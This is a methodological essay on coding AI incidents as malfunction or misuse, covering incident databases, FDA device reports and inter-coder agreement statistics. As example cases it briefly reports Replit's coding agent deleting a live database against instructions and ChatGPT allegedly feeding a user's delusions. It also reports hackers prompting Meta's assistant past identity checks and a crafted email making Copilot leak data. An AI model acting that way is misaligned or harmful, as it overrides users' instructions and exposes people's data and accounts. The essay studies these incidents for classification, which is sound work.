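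The attack on Meta's assistant fits the order less well. Hackers deliberately exploited an AI system to harm people, so a coder who read the first rule literally would place the case under malicious actors and misuse. In DISC, however, it has the security label. That label seems better because the hackers attacked the AI rather than using its intended output in their scheme. The first rule therefore needs an exception for attacks on the system.

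The six rules leave a bigger gap for careless use. None of them separates "overreliance and unsafe use", one of the 24 types, from a lack of robustness. The Key Largo crash could be coded as either, so the coder would have to choose whichever one the articles emphasise.

As a result, "misuse" covers different cases in DISC's two fields. The 43% share for malicious actors and misuse comes from the risk type. It includes intimate deepfakes, some of which people may have made by using nudify apps as intended, but excludes the attack on Meta's assistant. Allmendinger and colleagues also group some risk types as "system failures", including attacks on AI systems, false information and lack of robustness. A reader who treated that group as malfunctions would count the attack on Meta's assistant as one.

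### CSET's six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses intent where DISC uses purpose. She divides the ways AI leads to harm into six mechanisms, three of them intentional. The last column of the table shows how the definitions of malfunction and misuse apply to her categories.

| Mechanism | Intentional? | How the harm arises | Malfunction or misuse? |
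|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes | The developer builds a system to do harm, such as a nudify app. | Neither |
| AI misuse | Yes | A user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions. Users of the forum 4chan, for example, cloned celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings. | Misuse |
| Attack on an AI system | Yes | A cyberattack causes the harm, for example through prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards. | Misuse |
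| AI failure | No | The system errs, malfunctions, degrades or gives biased output. Errors in an Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home care for more than 19% of the people in the programme. | Malfunction |
| Failure of human oversight | No | People supervising a system fail to catch or overrule its mistakes, as with the English tests. | Malfunction, if the system erred |
| Integration harm | No | A working system does harm as a side effect of where someone deploys it, as at Starbucks. | Neither |

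This scheme has a clear advantage over a choice between two labels because it has categories for the nudify app and the Starbucks software. But it defines misuse more narrowly than DISC does. Hoffmann leaves out misuse without malice, such as a student having a chatbot do their homework, and George McGee's use of Autopilot would not count either. Hoffmann discusses driver-assistance crashes under both AI failures and failures of human oversight, which the scheme allows because several mechanisms can apply to one incident.

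Intent is also hard to establish from outside. Hoffmann acknowledges that it is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard somewhere in the middle. Whether a company designed a system to harm people or merely ignored the likely effects may be clear only from unpublished internal discussions. She therefore treats these borderline cases as unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise. A stated default is better than leaving each coder to guess, but it raises the count of unintentional harm.

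Hoffmann applied the scheme to a random sample of 200 AIID incidents and linked 89 of them to AI failure. In another 48, she could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders rarely know whether somebody misused an existing model or built one to do harm. Both mechanisms are intentional, so these cases don't affect a comparison of intentional and unintentional harm, but a count of misuse could rise by as many as 48 incidents, or 24% of the sample, if they were included.

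### The registry's four causal roles

*The Agent Incident Registry* instead classifies how the AI was involved in what happened. It assigns each of its 487 records one of four causal roles.

| Causal role | Meaning | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | The system took the consequential action. | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| AI as target | Someone targeted the AI system, or a weakness exposed it. | 69 | 29 (42%) |
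| Human acted on output | A person took the consequential action after relying on what the AI produced. | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Elicitation only | The source shows only that someone got the system to give a response. | 2 | 0 |

The label "agent acted" does not by itself indicate a malfunction. Only 82 of the 380 records in that group are safety failures with no attacker, such as the deletion of the Replit database. The other 298 involve attacks in the wild, disclosed weaknesses or research demonstrations. For example, the curators count it as agent action when a system fetches something without a person choosing to do so, even if an attacker's message triggered the fetch.

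The curators flagged the role as debatable in 113 records (23%). That is a high share for a question that sounds factual, and it is another reason not to base the choice between malfunction and misuse on who acted last.

DISC's coders record something similar in a separate field, where it cannot affect the purpose label. They note whether a person approved each decision, monitored the system and could step in, used it as a tool, or had no chance to intervene. Neither the person harmed nor an automatic procedure, such as a rule that suspends accounts, counts as the human in charge. This information is useful for studying safeguards. In the English test case, it would show that human review existed but did not help.

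### Four questions and a published table

A better procedure is to have coders answer four narrower questions, and to derive the label from their answers afterwards:

1. **Purpose:** Did the use that led to the harm accord with what the provider had presented the system as being for?
2. **Performance:** Did the system make an error, or fail to do something the provider said it would do?
3. **Intent:** Did anyone mean to cause harm, including the people who built or ran the system?
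4. **Attack:** Did someone interfere with the AI system itself, for example by manipulating its behaviour, extracting its data or shutting it down?

Attacks need their own question because DISC's "third party" combines people who attack an AI system with people who use one to attack somebody else, and the two call for different remedies. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) propose a reporting scheme just for AI security incidents, which they define as harmful events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. They regard unethical uses of AI as fundamentally different because there is no attacker. Their definition could be read to include an ordinary outage, which affects availability without an attack, so the question above asks explicitly whether someone interfered.

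Each answer is "yes", "no" or one of the codes for missing or conflicting evidence, and coders support it with a quotation where they can. Software then applies the following table.

| Purpose and attack | Performance | Derived label |
|---|---|---|
| Use outside the purpose, or an attack on the system | The system failed | Misuse with system failure |
| Use outside the purpose, or an attack on the system | The system worked, or the evidence does not settle it | Misuse |
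| Use within the purpose and no attack | The system failed | Malfunction |
| Use within the purpose and no attack | The system worked | Harm from intended use |
| Any other combination | Any answer | Undetermined |

"Misuse with system failure" identifies cases with both kinds of cause, so that an analyst can decide how to count them. The reference to attacks covers cases in which the user was using the system properly. For example, if someone asks an AI office assistant to summarise their email and a malicious message makes it leak their files, the attacker has misused the assistant but the user has not.

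Intent does not affect the label. Cases under each label are divided by whether anyone meant harm, which allows comparisons with schemes such as Hoffmann's.

Here is how five of the cases come out:

| Case | Within purpose? | System failed? | Harm meant? | Attack? | Derived label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starbucks shift software | Yes | No | No | No | Harm from intended use |
| Nudify app | Yes | No | Yes | No | Harm from intended use |
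| English test | Yes | Yes | No | No | Malfunction |
| Copilot screening CVs | No | Yes | No | No | Misuse with system failure |
| Meta support assistant | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misuse with system failure |

Some readers will object to seeing a nudify app under "intended use". They can use the intent column to count it with the other malicious cases without rereading any reports. If coders entered "misuse" directly, nobody else could tell which test they had used. The main benefit of recording four answers instead is that anyone who prefers a different definition can change the table and recalculate the totals.

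The procedure's drawback is that more fields mean more work and more unknowns, because public reports often lack the necessary facts. The registry's curators, for example, could not analyse the agents' authority, the reversibility of their actions or the money lost because they had too little information. If coders could answer each of the four questions for 90% of incidents, and the gaps fell at random, they could answer all four for only 66%. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the same sparse reports would tend to have several gaps, and because the table can produce a misuse label even when the performance question is unanswered. Still, some incidents that would have received a label from a single question will be coded "undetermined".

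That is partly an improvement, since a coder who has to choose between malfunction and misuse will often choose one without knowing whether the system failed. But it also adds a lot of work. With 1,000 incidents and two coders, the team needs 8,000 answers instead of 2,000, and has to look for a quotation for each. Tired coders may also choose a label first and then pick the answers that produce it. Hiding the table during coding would make this harder, though not impossible.

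A team that can't answer all four questions could drop intent, because the label doesn't depend on it. But its data would no longer separate the nudify app from the Starbucks software, and many policymakers may care more about that difference than about the one between malfunction and misuse.

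## Cases that are both malfunction and misuse

Coders can classify some incidents quickly using the four questions about purpose, performance, intent and attack, but others are hard to classify. The table applies the questions to six cases. Five are documented events, and the lawyer's brief represents a type of incident that codebooks use as an example.

| Case | Within purpose? | System failed? | Harm meant? | Attack? | Derived label |
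|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers get past the identity checks of Meta's support assistant | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misuse with system failure |
| A lawyer files court citations that an AI tool invented | Yes | Yes | No | No | Malfunction |
| Replit's coding agent deletes a live database | Yes | Yes | No | No | Malfunction |
| A crafted email makes Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data | No | Yes | No | Yes | Misuse with system failure |
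| A school's weapons detector mistakes a bag of chips for a gun | Yes | Yes | No | No | Malfunction |
| Students use a nudify app on photographs of classmates | Yes | No | Yes | No | Harm from intended use |

Only two of the six cases are labeled as both malfunction and misuse. People also contributed to the harm in the lawyer's case and at the school, but the labels do not record their contribution because they were using the systems for their intended purpose.

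### The six cases in detail

The hard question about the attack on Meta's assistant is whether the assistant performed correctly. Allmendinger and colleagues quote reports that the hackers needed only basic text prompts, and that the affected Instagram accounts included those of the retailer Sephora and the former Obama White House. The assistant failed in that it let the hackers skip an identity check, though someone could argue that it worked, since it did what they asked.

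The codebook should count a safeguard failure as a malfunction only if the provider advertises the safeguard or has built it in. If coders treated every harmful output as a failure, they would label nearly every case of misuse as both malfunction and misuse, and analysts could no longer use the combined label to find cases where a provider has something to repair.

The lawyer used a drafting tool to draft, and the tool got the law wrong, so the label is malfunction, even though lawyers are supposed to check their citations and some providers tell users to check output. Thubron notes in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI's terms forbid users to rely on output as their only source of truth. If coders read this as a limit on what ChatGPT is for, they would have to count any harm that came from believing a wrong answer as misuse. It seems better to take the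 purpose from what a provider offers the system for, and to ignore clauses about how far to trust it.

Replit's agent also malfunctioned when it deleted the database after repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* codes the agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a coding task that a user had given it. Some engineers would blame whoever gave the agent access to a live database. To code that as misuse, the coder would need a source showing that Replit had told customers not to do it.

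One OWASP agent risk that the registry uses, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", covers an agent that uses a permitted tool unsafely. The deletion seems to fit, but "misuse" in that phrase means misuse by the software, not by a person. An analyst who searched the registry for "misuse" could therefore count malfunctions.

The Copilot leak gets the combined label of malfunction and misuse although nobody meant any harm. A user had to start an interaction with Copilot before it retrieved the researchers' email. That user was using the assistant properly, but leaking data is not part of its purpose, so the coder answers "no" to the purpose question. The coder answers "yes" to the attack question because the method manipulates the system. That answer alone would be enough for a misuse label. The coder answers "no" to the intent question because the researchers were demonstrating a weakness. If a criminal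 had sent the same email, only the answer on intent would change.

The curators found no documented harm to a customer, so the leak is a hazard under the OECD's definitions, and a team counting incidents should leave it out whatever its label. A coder could easily miss this because the title of the paper the curators cite describes the exploit as "real-world".

The detector at the school near Baltimore made an error while doing its ordinary job. Jiao and colleagues call the error ordinary and blame the incident's severity on the procedure around it, in which armed police came without anyone having to confirm the alert. A better model would raise fewer false alarms, but the school would still need a way to handle the rest. This account is worth checking against local reporting. If someone had looked at the image and police had come anyway, the label would still be malfunction, but adding a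 confirmation step would not be the remedy.

A choice between two labels does not work for the nudify app. In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which circulated in messaging groups. This is use within purpose under DISC's rule on purpose, because the app did what it is evidently for. It also belongs to the "malicious actors and misuse" domain under DISC's rules on risk type, because that domain explicitly includes intimate deepfakes of individuals.

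Both DISC labels are correct under the rules. But a table that divides cases into malfunction and misuse has no correct column for this one. Leaving the case out would be no better, because the total would then omit a deliberate harm to children.

Jiao and colleagues coded the case as malicious use, but they describe the tool first as a commercial "nudification" app and later as a general-purpose image tool with no restriction on depicting identifiable minors. If it was a general-purpose tool, the students probably used it outside its purpose, and the derived label would be misuse. The remedies would also differ, because the maker of a general image generator can block requests for the kind of images that a nudification app's maker sells.

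Coders often can't find out which kind of tool somebody used. DISC lists 3,828 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, and in 1,706 of them (45%) the sources name no organisation that provided or deployed the system. Without a name, a coder can't look up how the provider presented the system, and these incidents may not all involve the misuse of a legitimate product.

### When the parties disagree about the label

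Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents write in their *First Amended Complaint* that he started using it in September 2024, mainly for help with schoolwork. They allege that it later helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

The two sides' arguments would support three different labels. OpenAI attributes the harm to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, and Thubron reports that the company cited terms forbidding users to ask for advice about suicide. His parents call ChatGPT a defective product, which suggests a malfunction. But in a passage quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they say the tragedy was "not a glitch" and resulted from deliberate design choices. Taken literally, this means the system worked as designed, and the label would be harm from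 intended use.

The evidence about ChatGPT's performance also conflicts, though all of the reported numbers could be correct. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court the chatbot had directed the teen to seek help more than 100 times. His parents say that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

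A coder with only these sources should probably answer "unclear" on both purpose and performance. Purpose is unclear because OpenAI's terms prohibit a kind of conversation that would otherwise be a normal use of a general-purpose chatbot. Performance is unclear because the two sides disagree about whether its safeguards worked. The derived label is then "undetermined". This leaves the count incomplete, but a coder who chose another label would be taking one side's word in a lawsuit.

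The case also shows that the intent question leaves unclear whether harm to oneself counts. The codebook should restrict the question to harm to others. Otherwise, analysts who select cases of intended harm will get suicides mixed in with scams and deepfakes.

Sometimes one party alleges both a malfunction and misuse. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces the complaint of a woman who says her former boyfriend stalked her. She alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, telling him that he was a "level 10 in sanity". She also alleges that he used it to write clinical-style psychological reports about her, which he distributed to humiliate her.

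If he was discussing his ideas with ChatGPT, he was probably using it within its purpose, and encouraging his delusions would be a malfunction. Writing reports to harass somebody is misuse. DISC's rules treat a continuous episode as one incident, so the coder would have one record with two harmful uses. The simplest rule is to answer "no" to the question about purpose if any use that contributed to the harm fell outside the system's purpose. If the codebook accepts allegations as evidence of failure, the derived label is misuse with system failure. If OpenAI disputed the failure and the evidence didn't settle it, the label would be misuse alone.

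The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's automated safety system deactivated the man's account, and that an employee reviewed and restored it the next day. If that is true, the system detected the danger and a person at the provider overruled it. The performance question covers only the system, and none of the other three questions fits the employee's decision, so coders would need another field to record it.

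### Use error and abnormal use

Medical device regulators would call a mistake like the lawyer's a "use error". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines this as an act, or a failure to act, whose result differs from what the manufacturer intended or the operator expected, according to Amoore's *A Structured Approach for Investigating the Causes of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2014). For example, a nurse makes a use error by setting the wrong breathing rate on a ventilator.

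The nurse is using a working ventilator for its purpose, so coders answering the four questions would label her case harm from intended use, the same label as the nudify app. The intent column would separate the two cases, but nothing would record her mistake. A codebook that covers systems with skilled operators therefore needs a fifth question: did somebody make a mistake in using the system, even if they used it for its purpose?

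IEC 62366-1, an international standard on the usability of medical devices, defines abnormal use as a deliberate act or omission that goes against normal use and that the manufacturer could not reasonably have prevented through the design of the user interface. An example would be a technician who knowingly disables an alarm, even without meaning any harm, provided the manufacturer had already done what it reasonably could to prevent this.

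Abnormal use is usually also misuse, but a use error may or may not be misuse. Some consumers relied on a home heart monitor to tell them whether they were having a heart attack. The monitor detects irregular rhythms but cannot detect heart attacks. In five reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it showed a normal rhythm during a heart attack, and the manufacturer attributed all five to use error. One of the users delayed seeking care.

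The monitor worked as designed, but these people used it for something it was not made to do, so the derived label is misuse. That label is correct as an answer about purpose, though it seems harsh for people who had misunderstood a reassuring message at a frightening moment. The answers on intent and mistakes show that nobody was abusing the product.

Coders of AI incidents should probably not try to identify abnormal use, because they would have to decide what the manufacturer could reasonably have prevented. To do that, they would need to know which designs it had considered and tested, and judging foreseeability raises much the same difficulty. They can record whether the person acted deliberately and leave the rest to a regulator.

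### What the medical device reports show

The FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database holds reports of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. They must also report malfunctions that harmed nobody, if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

Two reviewers classified 266 events in this database that involved devices using machine learning. The reports dated from January 2015 to October 2021 and covered 25 devices. The reviewers worked independently, then agreed on a single main cause for each event, consulting a third person when they were unsure.

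| Main cause | Events | Events that harmed a patient | Share that harmed a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem with the device | 248 | 33 | 13% |
| Problem with its use | 18 | 10 | 56% |

Use problems made up only 7% of the events but 23% of the harmful ones. An event that began with a use problem was 4.2 times as likely to have harmed a patient (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). A regulator who looked only at the number of events would therefore underestimate the importance of use problems.

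The reporting rules probably exaggerate this difference. A manufacturer has to report a dangerous malfunction even if it hurt nobody, but a nurse who enters a wrong setting and corrects it in time may never tell anyone. If harmless use problems are missing from the database, the recorded ones will look more dangerous than use problems in general. The comparison also includes only 18 use problems.

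The 93% share of device problems is misleading too, especially as a measure of faulty AI. Most of the device problems were failures to capture data, often because of mechanical faults such as parts that moved unexpectedly. The reviewers traced only 25 of the 266 events to errors in an algorithm. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 events, and without it, use problems could make up as much as 22% of the rest.

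*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 and found that the database's labels were often wrong. Of the 275 reports on one product, a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, the database labelled 231 (84%) as malfunctions, but the descriptions attributed many of these to user error. One user had put in an expired cartridge of test strips. Another report stated that the user had recognised his mistake and concluded that there had been "misuse of the device".

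The database's categories probably explain much of this. The event type can be death, injury or malfunction, which mixes outcomes with a cause. It has no value for user error, even though user error can be a factor in events that manufacturers have to report. If somebody gets a wrong reading from an expired cartridge and comes to no harm, the only value left is "malfunction".

The outcome labels were also unreliable. Both deaths in the dataset involved the glucose monitor, and neither report linked the death to the device. In another case, a patient's heart scan missed a serious problem. The company that analysed the scan reported an injury, then found that one of its analysts had made the mistake and that the software had worked.

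Babic and colleagues do not say how many of the 231 malfunctions were actually user errors, so nobody can correct the total from their article. Reading the descriptions would only partly help, because manufacturers write most of them. A manufacturer that investigates its own product and blames the customer may be right, but it has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

### Recoding 1,841 reports with a language model

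Reading so many descriptions takes a long time, so Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, tried using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 instead. They gave it the text of 1,841 reports on AI devices and the FDA's coding instructions, but not the codes the manufacturers had chosen. The model's event type differed from the manufacturer's in 119 reports, or about 6%.

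The team then sampled 90 reports where the two sets of codes differed, half in the event type and half in the device problem, a more detailed code chosen from a list of 487. Four human annotators judged which code suited each description better, without knowing which one came from the model.

When the annotators had a preference, they chose the model's event type 88% of the time and its device problem 74% of the time. Pairs of annotators who judged the same reports agreed 81% of the time on event type and 76% on device problem, but these agreement rates are imprecise because only 30 reports were judged twice.

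The 88% is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which annotators preferred the model's code to the manufacturer's. It doesn't measure the model's accuracy, because the team drew the sample from disagreements and about half of the event type comparisons were ties. The result is good evidence that the model usually had the better code when it disagreed with a manufacturer about the event type. It is much weaker evidence about the other 94% of reports, where both could have entered the same wrong code.

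The annotators also reviewed all six disagreements that involved a death. They unanimously agreed with the model's label in four of them. In three of these, the model had changed the label from death to malfunction, and in the fourth it had changed it from injury to death. Because the dataset contains so few deaths, a handful of corrections like these can change the total considerably.

Some disagreements about the device problem came from a gap in the coding rules. For an ultrasound system with faulty probes, manufacturers often chose "poor quality image", which is the symptom, whereas the model tended to choose "defective component", which is the cause. Both descriptions were true, so a codebook for AI incidents should specify whether coders enter the symptom or the cause.

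Recoding did not solve the problem with the glucose monitor. The model had to choose among death, injury and malfunction, and the team defined malfunction to include any event that was neither a death nor an injury. The model could therefore follow its instructions and still code the expired cartridge as a malfunction. A better coder would not fix this, because the scheme has no separate category for such events.

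### The objection that "user error" hides bad design

One of the deaths in that dataset involved a stroke patient who could not understand what staff said to her. She vomited and stopped breathing during a brain scan. According to the manufacturer's report, the equipment around her head and the position of the camera made it impossible to see her distress. Nothing in the scanner seems to have broken, and nobody misused it. A coder who had to choose either the device or the staff as the cause would leave out the layout of the room.

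Amoore argues that this kind of choice can keep investigators from seeing what went wrong. Poor design makes mistakes more likely, especially under stress, and even detailed training may not prevent them. Once an investigator has written "user error", the natural remedy is more training, and the next person has to use the same confusing controls. He cites a review of equipment problems in operating theatres, in which 43% involved how staff had configured or set the equipment, 37% involved equipment that was unavailable when needed, and only 34% involved a malfunction.

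Manufacturers' statements give some support to this objection. In several FDA reports, they wrote that the device had worked as designed and attributed the event to the user. But a maker of radiotherapy planning software added in two reports that it would consider improving usability to prevent similar errors.

There is also weak statistical evidence that unfamiliar designs lead people into mistakes. Li, He and colleagues measured how long after approval each device had its first report of human error. Devices with hardware changes from the earlier product on which their approval relied had about 2.5 times the rate of such first reports. But these devices also had more reports of hardware problems, so people may simply report more problems of every kind with them.

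Amoore's solution is for investigators to examine the device, the operator, the patient and the surrounding infrastructure, and record every cause they find. He identified 1,619 causes in 1,404 incidents this way. He classifies poor usability as a device fault, and a slip by the operator as an operator failure. He attributes misleading instructions to the device if the manufacturer wrote them and to the infrastructure if the hospital did.

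AI incident coders can do something similar by recording in one field whether somebody made a mistake in using the system, and in another whether a source reports that the design made the mistake more likely or failed to prevent its consequences. Both fields can be "yes" for the same incident.

In the Key Largo crash, for example, George McGee used Autopilot on a road it was not designed for and looked away while driving, so the coder answers "no" for the purpose field and "yes" for the mistake field. The parties dispute whether the car had a defect, so the coder marks performance as "unclear", and the derived label is misuse. Without the design field, anyone who saw only that label would miss that the jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility. That field also lets analysts find the crash whether they study driver behaviour or the design of driver assistance systems.

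Separate fields answer most of the objection, but they can only record facts that somebody has reported. Manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports on machine learning devices, and they have more reason to describe a customer's mistake than a flaw in their own design. Journalists usually find it easier to learn that a driver was distracted than to learn how the company tested its warnings. The design field will therefore contain more unknowns than the mistake field.

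The team should publish those unknowns alongside the other answers. Suppose users made mistakes in 20 incidents, and sources identified a design fault in two of them. Readers would probably blame the users, but they might reconsider if they knew that nobody had examined the design in 15 of the other 18.

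## Measuring agreement between coders

Rules for hard cases help only if two people who apply them choose the same labels. A team can test this by having two coders label some of the same reports without consulting each other. Several formulas measure agreement, and for the same set of labels one can give 0.05 and another 0.75.

### The procedure

1. **Sample.** Once the codebook is frozen, the team draws a random sample from the reports it is going to count. It leaves out pilot and training reports, because the coders have already discussed them.
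2. **Code independently and blind.** Two coders label every sampled report. Neither sees the other's labels, or any that a database or a language model has suggested. They work from the same articles and codebook as in the main coding, since reliability data must duplicate the process they are meant to test, as Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, points out.
3. **Compute agreement before any discussion.** Jiao and colleagues, for example, calculated theirs on 150 randomly chosen incidents before the coders tried to reach consensus.
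4. **Report it for every field, and for every category within a field.**
5. **Adjudicate.** The coders, or a third person, settle the disagreements to produce one final label. The team keeps the original labels, because nobody can recalculate agreement from the final ones.

A single average over all the fields would hide those with low agreement. Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *Getting the whole story*, had a second coder label events from 35 randomly chosen patient complaints at a London hospital. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.69 on whether a problem was clinical, managerial or about relationships, but 0.55 on the more specific type of problem. Anyone using the specific types would need the second figure.

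If software derives the label from the coders' answers, the team should measure agreement on both the answers and the label. Two coders may disagree about whether an incident was an attack and still have it labeled "misuse", because both thought the use fell outside the system's purpose.

The test of agreement should also include the codes for missing evidence. Van Dael and colleagues excluded from that comparison reports with too little information about harm, and *Inter-rater reliability of a national acute stroke register* dropped the answer "unknown" from its ordered fields. This simplifies the calculation, but it leaves out disagreements about whether the evidence supports a label at all, such as when one coder enters "malfunction" and the other "unknown". These may be the most common disagreements in incident coding.

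The agreement figure describes coders working alone. If three people label every report and the majority decides, the final labels will usually be more consistent than any one person's. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), reliability was 0.57 for one annotator's grade and 0.80 for a panel's average grade. A team that double-codes 200 reports and gives the other 2,000 to one person each should report the figure for one person.

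### One table worked in full

Suppose two coders label 200 reports as malfunction or misuse.

| | Coder B: malfunction | Coder B: misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: malfunction | 120 | 25 | 145 |
| Coder A: misuse | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| Total | 135 | 65 | 200 |

**Observed agreement** is the share of reports on which the coders chose the same label:

Po = (120 + 40) / 200 = 0.80

Some of that agreement would have occurred even if neither coder had read the reports. Coder A chose malfunction 72.5% of the time and Coder B 67.5%. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have chosen malfunction for about 0.725 × 0.675 of the reports and misuse for about 0.275 × 0.325.

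**Cohen's kappa** measures agreement between two coders after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Pe = (0.725 × 0.675) + (0.275 × 0.325) = 0.579

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.80 − 0.579) / (1 − 0.579) = 0.53

The coders therefore achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. With more than two categories, Pe is the sum of one such product for each category.

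**Krippendorff's alpha** is calculated from disagreement, and allows any number of coders and missing labels. The 200 reports have 400 labels, 280 for malfunction and 120 for misuse. The expected disagreement, De, is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the 400, without replacement, differ. The observed disagreement, Do, is the share of reports that the coders labelled differently, 40 out of 200.

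De = (2 × 280 × 120) / (400 × 399) = 0.421

alpha = 1 − Do / De = 1 − 0.20 / 0.421 = 0.53

With more categories, De adds up the chances for every pair of different labels. If some coders skipped some reports, the calculation uses only reports with at least two labels and weights each in proportion to its number of labels. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four coders label 12 items but leave 7 of the 48 spaces empty, and alpha can still be calculated easily, at 0.74. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposed alpha as the standard measure because of this flexibility.

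**Gwet's AC1** has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. In that term, p is the average share of labels that went to malfunction, 0.70.

Pe = 2 × p × (1 − p) = 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.42

AC1 = (0.80 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.66

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the AC1 chance term as the sum of p × (1 − p) over all K categories, divided by K − 1.

All of these are estimates from a sample. A simple approximation for the standard error of kappa is:

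SE = √(Po × (1 − Po) / n) / (1 − Pe) = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) / 0.421 = 0.067

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.39 to 0.66. A longer formula, which most statistical software uses, gives 0.40 to 0.65 here. The two intervals can differ much more when one category is rare, so it is better to calculate the interval with software. The irrCAC package for the statistics program R, available from CRAN, computes kappa, alpha, AC1 and simple agreement from a table like the one above.

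Kappa and alpha are almost equal in this example, but they can differ because alpha pools the coders' labels and kappa keeps them separate. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, calls them equivalent for two coders with no missing labels, which is not quite right. Suppose Coder A had chosen malfunction for 180 reports and Coder B for only 100, all of them among Coder A's 180. They would agree on 60% of reports. Kappa would be 0.20 and alpha 0.05, because alpha penalizes the difference between the coders' rates, which kappa takes as given. Alpha seems the better choice when the result is a count, since a coder who enters "misuse" five times as often as a colleague will produce a very different total.

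### When one category is rare

Now suppose the same two coders label 200 reports from another source, in which misuse is less common.

| | Coder B: malfunction | Coder B: misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: malfunction | 156 | 20 | 176 |
| Coder A: misuse | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

They agree on 160 reports, exactly as before, but most of the other measures change.

| Measure | First table | Misuse rare |
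|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 0.579 | 0.789 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Agreement on malfunction | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on misuse | 0.67 | 0.17 |

When nearly all the labels are the same, two coders will often match by chance, so the same observed agreement gives a lower kappa. This is called the prevalence effect. Feinstein and Cicchetti described it in 1990 as a paradox, in which agreement is high but kappa is low.

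In this table, though, the low kappa is informative. Each coder labelled 12% of the reports as misuse. If they had chosen those reports at random, they would have agreed on about 158 reports, including about three that both labelled as misuse. They actually agreed on 160, including four that both labelled as misuse. So there is hardly any evidence that the coders share an idea of what misuse is, although they agree on 80% of the reports. Checking only the totals would make the coding look perfectly consistent, because each coder reports 24 misuse cases.

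The last two rows of the comparison show where the trouble is. Agreement on a category is twice the number of reports that both coders put in it, divided by the number of times either of them used it:

Agreement on misuse = (2 × 4) / (24 + 24) = 0.17

If one coder calls a report misuse, the other does so only 17% of the time. Calculating this figure doesn't require estimating how often coders would agree by chance, and it is probably the easiest measure for an outsider to understand. A team should publish it for every category it intends to count. With more than two categories, the team can treat each as a yes-or-no question and repeat the calculation.

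Kappa can be well above zero even when a category is rare. The annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* answered yes to one question 11.8% of the time, almost the same as the share of misuse here, and their kappa was 0.41. They agreed on the rare answer much more often than these coders did.

### Whether AC1 should replace kappa

Some researchers respond to the prevalence effect by reporting AC1 instead. The statistician Kilem Gwet argued for it in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). In one of his examples, two raters code 125 cases. Both say "present" for 118, and they disagree on the other seven. They agree on 94% of cases, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet found this counterintuitive and thought the raters should get a high score, which they do with AC1 (0.94).

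Kappa's chance term is calculated as if the coders guessed on every report. Gwet instead assumed that a coder is certain about some reports and picks between the two categories at random for the others. Coders can then agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and in those cases they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often coders guess, so Gwet estimated it from the labels, taking an even split between categories as a sign of a lot of guessing and a lopsided split as a sign of little. His estimate is 4 × p × (1 − p), and half of that is the chance term in AC1.

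In practice, a single report can also change kappa greatly when a category is very rare. Suppose two coders agree on malfunction for 197 of 200 reports, agree on misuse for one, and split on the other two. Kappa is 0.49. If one coder recodes the shared misuse case as malfunction, kappa falls to −0.01, while AC1 falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa did.

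In the same example, AC1 stays at about 0.98 even when the coders do not agree on a single case of misuse. Gwet's raters likewise did not agree on any of the seven cases that either of them called "absent". Their score of 0.94 is badly misleading if the purpose is to find the rare cases.

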